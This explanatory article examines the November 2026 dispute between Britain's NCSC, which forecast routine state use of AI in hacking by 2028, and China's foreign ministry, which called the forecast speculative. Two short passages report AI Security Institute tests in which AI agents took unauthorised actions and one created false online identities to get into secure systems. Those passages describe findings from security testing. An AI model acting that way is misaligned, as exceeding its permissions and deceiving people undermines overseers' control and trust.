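# China's rejection of British claims about AI and Chinese cyber attacks, November 2026

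## The exchange of November 2026 and the bodies behind it

On 3 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on cyber security, said China, Russia and other states were highly likely to be using artificial intelligence (AI) routinely in hacking by 2028. It also named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. The next day a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the claims speculation without evidence and accused Britain of reviving old hacking allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

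### The sequence of events

The British warning followed earlier statements by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. In April 2026 he told a government conference in Glasgow that China's military and intelligence agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication", as The Record reported. In June he predicted that by 2028 hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026).

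The NCSC published its annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, covering the twelve months to 31 August 2026, on 3 November. News agencies evidently had the material in advance, because Reuters' report, carried by The Straits Times as *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), and the Associated Press's, carried by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), both went online within ten minutes of midnight, London time. Horne spoke later that day. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (2026), as the NCSC titled it, opens with a woman running for an underground train, whose life takes one of two courses depending on whether she catches it. Much of what the agencies quoted was a similar warning to British organisations that had "got away with" cheap technology and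 now had a choice to make. Horne also accused Russia of sustained attempts to get into British military networks, and Iran of malicious operations worldwide. The remarks that drew a response, those about China, were a small part of the whole.

The first Chinese commentary appeared the same evening, at 22:58 Beijing time. In *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (2026), Guo and Li of the Global Times quoted Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy, who dismissed the British claim as grandstanding and said that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon. Xiao does not speak for the government. Guo and Li took their account of the review from two British newspapers, the Guardian and the Independent.

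China's foreign ministry gave its official answer on Wednesday 4 November, at its regular press conference in Beijing. A reporter from Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked the spokesperson Mao Ning to comment on the British report. Mao replied that China had "noted the relevant reports" and expressed "grave concern", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 4, 2026* (2026). The transcript misdates the British review to 3 October. The error is only in the English version. Jiemian's Chinese account of the same exchange, *英政府报告称2028年中国“极有可能”频繁利用AI搞黑客活动，外交部回应* (2026), was online by 15:33 Beijing time with the right date.

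The exchange seems to have stopped there. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026), the record of the next day's briefing, contains no mention of the subject. News searches up to early December found no British reply to Mao and no statement on the review from the Chinese embassy in London.

The embassy's apparent silence is slightly surprising, since it had answered British intelligence agencies twice in the preceding months. In June it condemned an espionage warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and its partners in the "Five Eyes" alliance of English-speaking countries, calling it a case of "thief crying catch thief" (Global Times, *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency*, 2026). In October it described new claims by MI5's head as "completely fabricated and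 malicious slander" (Global Times, *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head's claims*, 2026). Perhaps the embassy thought the ministry's answer was enough, or it may have made a statement that no news outlet reported.

### How the news travelled

Chinese state media published Mao's remarks in several languages within a day. Xinhua, the state news agency, issued them in English (Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026)) and French (Xinhua's *La Chine exprime sa profonde inquiétude face aux accusations spéculatives* (2026)) on the evening of 4 November, and in Russian a few hours later. The state broadcaster, China Radio International (CRI), published a Hindi version on 4 November and described the British allegations as baseless in the headline.

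State agencies in third countries passed the remarks on with little change. The Russian agency Sputnik repeated them on its Chinese service the same afternoon in *中国外交部：英方将网络安全问题政治化 无助于增进中英互信* (2026). Deeb's *China rejects UK claims over potential use of AI in cyberattacks* (2026), written for the Syrian state agency SANA, relied on Xinhua and dated the briefing to Thursday, a day after it took place. All of these reports go back to one answer at one press conference, so their number does not strengthen the Chinese case.

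The British claim also changed as it was relayed. The NCSC's forecast about 2028 covered China, Russia and other states, but Phoenix TV mentioned only China in its question to Mao. The NCSC used the phrase "most sophisticated and sustained" to describe the challenge that Britain faces from current Chinese cyber activity in general. The ministry's English transcript applies the phrase to the AI hacking that the NCSC expects by 2028, which makes the British claim considerably more dramatic than it was. Xinhua repeated this version in English and French. The Chinese wording is looser and can equally be read as calling China itself the challenge.

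Reuters and the Associated Press published a day and a half before Mao spoke, so their reports do not include the response. Reuters could only note that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran had denied similar accusations in the past.

### Who speaks with what authority

The NCSC is part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British intelligence agency that intercepts and analyses communications. Horne (2024), in *NCSC CEO's speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, described its public mission as making Britain "the safest place to live and work online". It advises organisations and helps them when attackers get in. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review* on the technology site The Next Web, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year under review, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant.

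So the NCSC can draw on both secret intelligence and its own casework, and the public sees only part of either. The agency does not make foreign policy. Jarnecki (2025) wrote of the previous year's edition, in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, that the review "is not a vehicle for announcing government policy" and should not be one. Mao nonetheless addressed the complaint to "the UK" as a whole. That is not unreasonable, because the NCSC is an arm of the state and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke publicly in support of the review's message. But an agency's threat assessment is different from a government's decision to act on it, and this distinction matters for the Chinese charge that the motive was political.

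On the Chinese side, only Mao spoke for the government. The foreign ministry's spokespersons take turns at the regular briefings and state the official position, and Chinese embassies repost the transcripts. They are diplomats, so their statements carry political weight but no particular technical weight. When Britain imposed sanctions on two China-based companies in December 2025 over alleged cyber attacks, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced "serious protests" in both Beijing and London, according to Guo and Li. In November 2026 Mao expressed concern and mentioned no formal protest. This looks like a milder response, which would fit the milder provocation, since Britain had published a forecast and had not punished anyone.

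Xinhua and Global Times both belong to the Chinese party-state. Xinhua relays official statements, usually in the official wording. Global Times is a combative tabloid under the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and it looks for outside experts who will go further than a diplomat would. A quotation from Xiao in Global Times shows what the authorities are content to see in print, not what the government has formally said.

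The two outlets also translate the statement differently, which can give the false impression that there were two. Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026) uses "serious" where the ministry's translators chose "grave". In it, Mao also accuses Britain of pouring "new wine" into an "old bottle", an image that the ministry's English version omits. The Xinhua report by 孙 and 马 (2026), *外交部：对英方使用推测性语言抹黑中国表示严重关切*, confirms that the image is in the Chinese original.

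### The basic terms

*Critical national infrastructure* means the services a country cannot do without, such as energy, water, transport, health, food and finance. Much of it now depends on computers that control physical equipment. Horne's examples, reported by the Associated Press on ABC News, include electricity switching, waterworks sluice gates and industrial refrigeration. Hackers had attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets in October.

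*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. In 2023 a ransomware gang stopped Royal Mail, the British postal company, from sending parcels abroad for weeks. Ransomware is mostly used by criminals, and in April Horne ranked it among the criminal threats that remain the most common risk to organisations, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The November review's most widely reported prediction was that attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. As Constantin reports it, that prediction names no state. It is separate from the forecast about China, Russia and others, though both give the same date.

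A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use to get in. In late October 2026 governments and companies hurried to install updates after the AI-assisted discovery of two critical flaws in a programming language on which about 70% of the world's websites depend. In theory the flaws could have let an attacker take over a web server without a password. This example is in slight tension with the NCSC's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to speed up familiar techniques than to find new flaws.

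*Attribution* is the judgement of who carried out a cyber attack, and on whose behalf. Britain and the European Union attributed an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. The NCSC says that 500,000 people could have lost power had the attack succeeded. An attribution concerns a past event, so the accused can at least ask to see the evidence. The NCSC's statement about China's future use of AI is a forecast about 2028, so there is no past incident to examine.

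A *state-linked group* is a group of hackers judged to work for a government, as staff or contractors. The two companies under British sanctions since December 2025 are alleged contractors. Britain said their activities had links to the Chinese government, and China rejected this. The term "linked" is used even when there is considerable uncertainty about the connection. In a June lecture, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about 75% of them were linked to states. The 75% figure is based on the NCSC's judgements, and the summary does not break it down by country.

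A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from its rival OpenAI, were frontier models in the summer of 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on them had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released well-known examples. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close a hacker's account, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do either once a hacker has downloaded it.

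### Two meanings of "Chinese AI threat"

People who speak of a threat from Chinese AI may mean that the Chinese state uses AI to hack, or that AI products made in China are unsafe for their users, for instance because a chatbot passes on confidential data or a coding assistant writes insecure programs. These claims are independent, since a Chinese state-linked group could use an American model to hack, and a Chinese chatbot could leak data without a hacker's involvement.

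The British claim of November 2026 was about the Chinese state using AI to hack. The NCSC told organisations to keep devices up to date, restrict administrator access and back up important files. This advice applies whichever country's AI model an attacker uses.

Chinese accounts of the dispute tend to lose the distinction. The Global Times headline refers to British claims "regarding Chinese AI", and the article refers to a threat "posed by China's artificial intelligence". China Radio International's Korean service introduced Mao's remarks as a response to the mention of China's AI in the British report (CRI's *외교부 "영국의 사이버 안보 문제 정치화, 중·영 신뢰 증진에 도움 안 돼* (2026)). Even the question to Mao differs between languages. In the ministry's English version, Britain calls China a leading developer of "AI-cyber capability", but in the Chinese version that Jiemian printed, Britain calls it a major power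 in AI technology, which covers the whole industry.

The shift helps Mao's accusation. If Britain had warned the world against Chinese AI products, it would be fairly natural to suspect it of trying to hurt the companies that make them. A warning about state hackers supports that suspicion less directly. It does not remove it entirely, since a government that fears what another state can do with AI also has a reason to want that state's AI to advance more slowly.

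## What the British agency said about China and AI

The British case comes from three documents that the NCSC published in November 2026: its annual review, a separate assessment of AI in hacking, and the text of Horne's launch speech. Their content overlaps a good deal, but some of the wording is much more careful than the rest. This matters because Mao's complaint was partly about wording.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* is the most technical of these publications and covers current trends and projections to 2028. It was written by NCSC Assessment, a team of analysts who combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The annual review is for a wider readership. In its chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally, but is highly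 likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Horne's speech and the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, both urged British organisations to take security more seriously. The release's headline describes Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The underlying forecast is that one such attack, with ransomware, is highly likely. The headline omits the probability and refers to attacks in the plural, so anyone who read only the headline would think the NCSC more certain than its analysts were.

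### The probability yardstick

Most of the disputed claims contain the phrase "highly likely". In British intelligence work this is a technical term. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across the government, issues a scale that ties such phrases to ranges of probability, so that a minister and an analyst do not read the same word differently. In an earlier assessment of AI and hacking, which looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC told readers that its analysts use this yardstick every time they make a judgement or prediction. The ranges are approximate:

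| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

When the NCSC calls an event highly likely, it means there is a 10% to 20% chance that the event will not happen. If its analysts are well calibrated, some of their "highly likely" forecasts should fail, so a single failure would not prove much against them.

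The yardstick can mislead when a writer uses one of its phrases casually. If "unlikely" in the review's summary is read literally, there is a roughly one in three chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want, which is probably higher than the NCSC intended.

A probability also doesn't indicate the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst can reach 85% from many intercepted messages or from general reasoning about where technology is going, and would use the same phrase in either case.

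### The forecasts about AI

The NCSC made two forecasts about AI and hacking for 2028 that received wide attention, and only one of them mentions China.

In a sentence Constantin quotes from the review, the NCSC judges it highly likely that by 2028 China and Russia, along with "other nation states", "will routinely use AI cyber" in pursuit of their geopolitical aims. "AI cyber" is the NCSC's shorthand for AI in hacking. The context makes it fairly clear that the NCSC meant adversaries, but the sentence doesn't include a word such as "hostile", so "other nation states" could literally include Britain's allies or Britain itself.

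The NCSC's forecast would be correct even if the hackers "routinely" used AI only for simple tasks, such as having a chatbot polish their phishing emails every day. It would also be correct if their AI agents routinely broke into power companies unaided. The NCSC does not claim in the forecast that the hackers will succeed more often or do more damage, although elsewhere in the review it does expect greater scale and efficiency.

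The other forecast is that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This is easier to check than a forecast about routine use because it concerns a single event, but "AI-powered" is also open to interpretation. A criminal might have a model write the malware and then use it in the ordinary way, or the malware might itself query a model during the attack to decide what to do next. The forecast is much more likely to come true if the first kind counts.

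News agencies changed the certainty of these forecasts when reporting them. The Associated Press, on ABC News, wrote that Britain "will likely face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, which is weaker on the yardstick than the NCSC's wording. Reuters used the stronger "must expect" in its headline in The Straits Times.

### The claims about China alone

Reuters quoted in advance the sharpest sentence about China in Horne's speech. Horne was to say that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to mount AI-assisted operations against Britain's critical national infrastructure "and other strategic targets". He would then describe China's activity as "the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the UK faces".

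Horne makes three claims in this sentence, about what China intends, how well placed it is, and how good its hackers already are. He calls the intent "highly likely" but introduces the claim with "We know that", which is odd because an analyst who knew that China had the intent would not need the qualifier. Presumably the analysts supplied "highly likely" and a speechwriter wrote the rest.

"Operations" can mean sabotage, spying, or quietly gaining access to a system to keep the option of sabotaging it later. Horne's claim would be true if China intended to use AI for any of these, so it does not imply that China plans to cut off Britain's electricity. He also did not accuse China of having already used AI to attack British infrastructure.

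The claim that China is "best positioned" ranks it above other states that might act against Britain, presumably Russia, Iran and North Korea, but does not give an absolute level of ability. It's unclear whether "highly likely" applies to this ranking. Reuters seems to have thought so, since its report called China "likely the best equipped". Constantin applies the phrase only to the intent and reports the ranking as a flat statement. The grammar allows both readings, and the difference matters somewhat because a flat statement needs stronger evidence than a probable one.

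Horne's description of Chinese activity as the most sophisticated and sustained challenge is a judgement about the present and does not depend on AI. It continues what he had said in Glasgow in April. But in the speech he joined it to the claim about AI with the loose phrase "with their activity representing", so a listener could easily take the whole sentence to be about AI. This partly excuses the mistake in the Chinese foreign ministry's English transcript.

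### Russia and Iran

The NCSC described China as the most sophisticated and sustained challenge. Russia was the most audacious threat, according to Constantin, and the agency said groups linked to Iran showed how hackers can cause indiscriminate disruption at scale.

Horne said Russia was deliberately running campaigns that stay below the threshold of armed conflict, the Associated Press reports. The review includes a case study of the attack on Poland's energy grid that Britain blames on the FSB. Horne said Iran's hackers had attacked Britain and pursued people the Iranian government considers a threat.

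Little of this was about AI. Russia appears by name in the forecast of routine use, and Iran comes under "other nation states" at most. The NCSC's most concrete example of a state attacking infrastructure was also Russian. Its comments on China were more about skill, persistence and likely intentions. That makes the Chinese part of the warning harder to illustrate but not less likely to be true, since a skilled spy with access to a power company's network has good reason to do nothing visible with it.

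### Why the NCSC expects AI to help attackers

The NCSC argues that AI speeds up what hackers already do. The technology blog The IT Nerd, in a 2026 post on the review, lists the stages of an attack that AI accelerates: reconnaissance (studying a target), social engineering (tricking people into giving access), finding vulnerabilities, and writing exploits (programs that make use of a vulnerability). Constantin reports that the NCSC considers it "almost certain" that AI will be a "force multiplier", meaning that it lets attackers do more with the skills they already have.

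The effect on patching is the most important part of the argument. When a software company learns of a flaw, it writes a correction, called a patch, which its customers then have to install. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't yet installed the patch. Working out an exploit used to take a capable person days or weeks, which gave slow organisations some time. If a model can do the same work in hours, customers will have less time to install the patch, but they will still take about as long as before because they may have to test it before installing it on a hospital system or a water pump.

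There are also more patches to install, and a patch only helps once someone has installed it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Horne as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne presented this as partly good news, because AI allows defenders to find and fix flaws faster than ever.

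Old equipment makes this worse. Many organisations run systems that the manufacturer no longer supports, so they will never be patched. Others put off upgrades to save money. Horne therefore expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He added that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us", but that attackers would find vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, and would do so on a scale that used to be impossible.

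The year's incidents are reasonably consistent with this. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited an internet-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts, or exploited a remote access service. State-linked groups often work in the same way. The NCSC says that even their attacks frequently exploit flaws with an available patch that the victim had not installed in time. So a state can benefit from AI even if it gains no new techniques from it.

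The argument for singling out China seems to be that AI is a force multiplier. If AI multiplies the skill that hackers already have, the most skilled gain the most in absolute terms, and the NCSC considers China the most sophisticated of Britain's adversaries. This argument is sensible but not conclusive. AI might instead help weak groups more than strong ones, by giving them abilities that elite hackers already have, which would shrink China's lead.

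Martin adds that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered vulnerabilities, which the NCSC's critics could cite. The NCSC would presumably answer that the discoveries come first. The Five Eyes intelligence partners had said something similar in a June alert, which was almost five months old by November. They warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

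The NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" in the long run, because they own the systems under attack, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on them. Attackers have to work in unfamiliar systems without attracting attention. But the NCSC warned that the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment.

### The June lecture

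Horne had already given a version of the 2028 forecast on 17 June 2026, in the annual security lecture of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. News reports such as The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) led with his figures on state-linked attacks.

Horne spoke briefly about AI, saying that recent frontier models had proved effective at finding flaws in the technology people rely on. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he then cited "our latest assessment" that it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI against "known vulnerabilities in legacy technology in our critical national infrastructure". RUSI's own summary of the lecture uses "likely", which means 55–75% on the yardstick rather than 80–90%, so Horne's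 words are the better guide.

Horne was quoting an existing assessment, so the NCSC's analysts must have settled on the date at least four and a half months before the annual review. The June forecast was narrower than those in November. It concerned old flaws in old equipment. Horne warned in the same lecture that Russia, China and Iran were increasingly targeting essential services, but in the forecast itself he referred only to "attackers" and did not say which of those countries would use AI. By November the NCSC had added the forecast of routine use, in which it named China and Russia, and the prediction about ransomware.

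The lecture had the same practical purpose as the November speech. Horne argued that action was most useful in what he called the near space, the defences of the organisations under attack. He said too many serious incidents were possible only because "the fundamentals are not in place".

### The year's incidents

The NCSC's own figures for the year to August 2026 fit less easily with the idea of growing danger. Reports rose by about 6%, from 1,727 the year before to 1,831. Cases that needed support fell by about a fifth, from 429 to 337, and nationally significant incidents fell by about 60%, from 204 to 80. The figures for the year before are from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

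British authorities grade cyber incidents on six levels and call the top three "nationally significant". There were 89 such incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 the next year and 80 the year after, so the middle year looks like the exception. At the time, the jump to 204 was major news, and the NCSC presented it as a sign of a worsening threat.

The drop is puzzling because Horne had not described one in the spring. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports him as saying in April that Britain was still dealing with four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had held relatively steady since October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quotes him calling the number "fairly steady". More than thirty weeks of the review year had passed by then. At four a week, thirty weeks would bring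 120 incidents, but the NCSC's total for the entire year is 80.

The NCSC appears not to have explained this in public. Horne may have been using an average over the previous twelve months, which would have included the bad summer of 2025 and hidden a fall that had already begun. The NCSC may also have changed how it grades incidents, or begun to count several connected attacks as one. A real fall in serious attacks is possible too. Without an explanation, it is not safe to say that serious attacks on Britain more than halved, but the figures do not show that they are rising.

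The totals don't disprove the forecast about AI either, because Horne was predicting a rise in the coming months. They also don't separate out the attacks in which hackers used AI, or those that the NCSC attributes to China, so they could have risen or fallen for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. The NCSC cites government research which estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. A single attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said the attack was one reason the economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

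### What the NCSC asked for

The NCSC called on organisations in Britain to invest urgently in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, as well as to take the basic measures on updates, administrator access and backups. Horne said executives who did nothing would one day have to explain to customers and investors why they had ignored the warnings.

Companies have not always had much reason to heed Horne's appeals, which have so far had limited effect. Martin recalls that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but that the commercial incentives to do so were "not sufficient". Shortly before the review, the British government's budget included a plan to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Such a rule would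 put pressure on companies to make their products more secure.

The government is also using AI for its own defence. In Project DROMOS, officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in government networks. They had planned a four-week pilot, but extended it to live systems, where the models found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. The NCSC will provide the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents, which will run inside organisations.

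## What China said in reply

Mao Ning's answer of 4 November 2026 is fewer than 130 words long in the ministry's English transcript. She gave no examples and cited no documents, so readers have to infer much of the reasoning, partly from other Chinese statements.

### The Chinese text and its translations

Mao spoke in Chinese, so the Chinese wording is the best guide to what she meant. Zhou (2026), in *英方称中国未来“极有可能”利用AI开展黑客行动，外交部驳斥*, reported it for the newspaper Beijing Daily in the same order as the ministry's English transcript. The two main English versions depart from it in different places:

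| Chinese, in literal translation | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Global Times |
|---|---|---|
| serious concern (严重关切) | "grave concern" | "serious concern" |
| using speculative language to smear China | "wanton speculative accusation" | "speculative language to smear China" |
| putting the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI in the "old bottle" of hacking | "rehashing hacking allegations as a pretext to curb China's AI development" | keeps the wine and the bottle |
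| this erroneous practice | "this type of action" | "such erroneous practice" |
| global cooperation on governing AI safety or security (安全 covers both) | "global AI security governance" | "AI safety governance" |

The difference between "grave" and "serious" means little, since Xinhua used "grave" in English and the equivalent of "serious" in its Russian report. The other differences matter slightly more. The ministry's translators dropped "smear" and "erroneous" and changed "suppress" to "curb", which makes the official English milder than what Mao said. They also added "wanton", which has no counterpart in the Chinese, and Xinhua removed it from its English report.

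In Chinese, Mao objected to the "language" that Britain had used. The ministry's English version uses "accusation" instead. The Chinese wording fits better, because the NCSC had made a forecast and had not accused China of any particular AI-assisted attack.

### Speculation without evidence

The complaint that Britain was speculating has considerable merit. China has no past incident to dispute, and its officials cannot see all the evidence behind the forecast because the NCSC relies partly on classified intelligence. The word "routinely" is also so vague that even in 2028, China could hardly prove that its hackers did not routinely use AI.

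Horne also said that China wants to use AI for operations against targets such as another country's electricity or water supply. This is a more serious claim than saying that China could interfere with those supplies, as many states could, because it describes a hostile government. In the sentence that The Straits Times carried from Reuters, Horne gave no reason for thinking that China wants to do this.

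Chinese officials may well have taken "highly likely" as an admission that Britain was guessing. The question to Mao included the phrase in quotation marks but not the British probability scale. A reader who doesn't know the scale would naturally take the phrase for rhetoric.

Mao did not say what evidence would have satisfied China. This leaves a gap in her argument, because a warning to possible victims usually needs less proof than an accusation, and some warnings are reasonable before anyone can prove them.

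### The old bottle and the new wine

Mao said that Britain had long politicised cyber security, presumably meaning that British governments use technical findings about who hacked whom to serve their foreign policy. She named no case, but in Global Times the evening before, Guo and Li had given the example of Britain's December 2025 sanctions on two companies based in China. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the ministry at the time, had called the sanctions "political manipulation under the pretext of cybersecurity".

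"Putting new wine in an old bottle" is a common Chinese expression for giving new content a familiar form. In Mao's use, the familiar form is the hacking allegation and the new content is the suppression of Chinese AI. The ministry's English translation, "rehashing", loses some of the meaning because it suggests that Britain was only repeating itself, when Mao meant that Britain was using an old charge for a new purpose.

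She did not explain how a threat assessment would suppress Chinese AI, but a government could cite one to justify keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. Foreign customers might also become uneasy and avoid Chinese models.

Eight days later Mao made a similar argument against the United States, this time explicitly. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026), a BBC reporter asked how China would react if a spying scandal at Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, led to tighter limits on technology exports. Mao replied that the United States should stop inventing stories about Chinese spies "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions". Export restrictions were a real possibility in the American case, whereas the NCSC asked for investment in British defences, so Mao's charge against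 Britain depends much more on a guess about motive.

Chinese officials would say the two answers are similar because Western governments keep doing the same thing, while a sceptic would say the ministry has a stock reply to security allegations involving technology.

### Trust, standing and the United Nations

Mao said that Britain's conduct would not help trust between the two countries and would damage Britain's credibility in international cooperation on AI safety. The remark about credibility was well aimed, because Britain has tried to build a reputation for bringing rivals together on this subject. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, which signed the closing declaration. To play this role, Britain has to seem reasonably fair to all the countries involved. If Chinese officials conclude that British talk of AI risk is a way of holding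 China back, they will probably be less willing to tell British officials about dangerous behaviour in Chinese models.

If the NCSC's analysts believe their forecast, withholding it to please China would also harm the British organisations that need the warning, and Britain's allies would trust it less. Mao's argument is therefore strongest against a warning that is false or exaggerated, so it depends on her first complaint about evidence.

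Mao also said that AI-related cyber risks are a challenge common to all countries and that states should write new rules for them at the United Nations. The British documents do not contradict the claim that all countries face these risks. The summary of the NCSC's chapter on AI refers to "hostile actors" without naming a state, and criminals can use AI to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as a British one. Mao did not say what the new rules should forbid or how anyone would enforce them.

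The choice of the United Nations matters to China because China has a seat and a veto there, whereas Britain shares its intelligence warnings with a small group of allies. This fits Mao's answer in June to a reporter's question about Western reports of a Chinese-American race in AI. She said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers, according to *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026). On this view, the British warning is an example of the bloc politics that China wants the United Nations to replace.

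Mao ended by saying that AI development should be open and for the good of all, and that AI should remain "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese she introduced this as something China has always maintained (一贯主张), and it doesn't answer anything in the British review.

### What Mao left out

Mao called the forecast a smear, which implies that it is false, but she did not say that China would refrain from using AI in hacking, or that it does not hack. Guo Jiakun had been more explicit in December 2025, when he said that China "stands against hacking" and fights it under the law. Mao may have thought that China had denied such claims often enough. A denial about 2028 would also have amounted to a promise, and few governments would want to promise that their intelligence services will do without a useful tool.

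Mao made no counter-accusation against Britain in November either, although she had criticised the United States in March 2026. A reporter had asked her then about American plans for AI companies to help look for weaknesses in China's power grids and utilities that could be exploited in a war. She called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), and said that China would protect its cyber security "with all measures necessary", as Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry* (2026) reported.

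She did not announce any penalty either. Three weeks earlier, China had taken countermeasures against Paraguay's communications minister and Belize's foreign minister under its law against foreign sanctions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *2026年10月12日外交部发言人毛宁主持例行记者会* (2026) records Mao's reasons, which included spreading "false information" about Chinese cyber attacks. Her main complaint was the ministers' dealings with Taiwan, so their cases are not really like Britain's. But they show that China sometimes treats a hacking allegation as part of the grounds for punishing a foreign official, which it chose not to do with Britain.

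### Xiao Xinguang's argument

Unlike Mao, Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy accused the West in return. He told Global Times that Western countries had "spared no effort" in turning AI into a weapon. He said Western institutions were the first to discover that AI could hack in this way and had then smeared China and others, which he considered illogical. He concluded that the West wants to keep the ability to attack other countries with AI at will, while denying them "the right to build their own deterrent and countermeasure capabilities". He added that a few British politicians and agencies had backed an American push to let private companies carry out cyber attacks for the state.

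A deterrent is a means of hitting back that discourages an enemy from attacking first. Xiao's underlying claim is that China needs one because others can already use AI against it. This argument is familiar in military affairs and isn't unreasonable. If one side has a weapon and objects when the other acquires it, the other will suspect the objection has little to do with safety.

Guo and Li supplied the evidence for this in their own text. They cited a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, to use its Mythos model in offensive operations. The report supports Xiao's claim about the United States fairly well, although the newspaper could not establish whether Anthropic's engineers were assisting live operations. Guo and Li also cited tests by the British AI Security Institute in which an AI agent created false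 online identities to get into secure systems. This example is much weaker, because the institute was testing models for dangerous behaviour and published its findings, rather than secretly building a weapon.

Xiao's charge of faulty logic also fails as he puts it, because a country can discover a capability, use it, and correctly predict that its rivals will use it too. A complaint about a double standard would have been stronger, although a double standard would not make the NCSC's forecast wrong. It is hard to justify treating AI-assisted hacking as a threat when China does it and as ordinary defence when an ally does.

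Xiao's argument makes the forecast more plausible. If China is entitled to an AI deterrent and builds one, its hackers will presumably use AI routinely. They may also need access to foreign networks in advance, because breaking into a well-defended system can take months and a deterrent has to be ready when it is needed. British officials would find it very hard to tell this access from preparation for an attack. Xiao was in effect defending conduct that Mao had treated as British speculation.

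The reporter who questioned Mao in March quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position who reasoned the same way, calling the plans for China's power grids "a response to what's coming out of China". Each side can describe its preparations as a response to the other's, and both may be sincere.

Some of what Xiao said has official backing. Mao had already blamed the United States for instability in cyberspace, and "all measures necessary" could include a deterrent. But Xiao's account of the British motive is his own and differs from Mao's. Mao said that Britain wants to hold back Chinese AI development, which would harm companies and researchers throughout the industry. Xiao said that the West wants to stop China from getting the means to defend itself and hit back. Both could be true, but evidence for one would not necessarily support the other.

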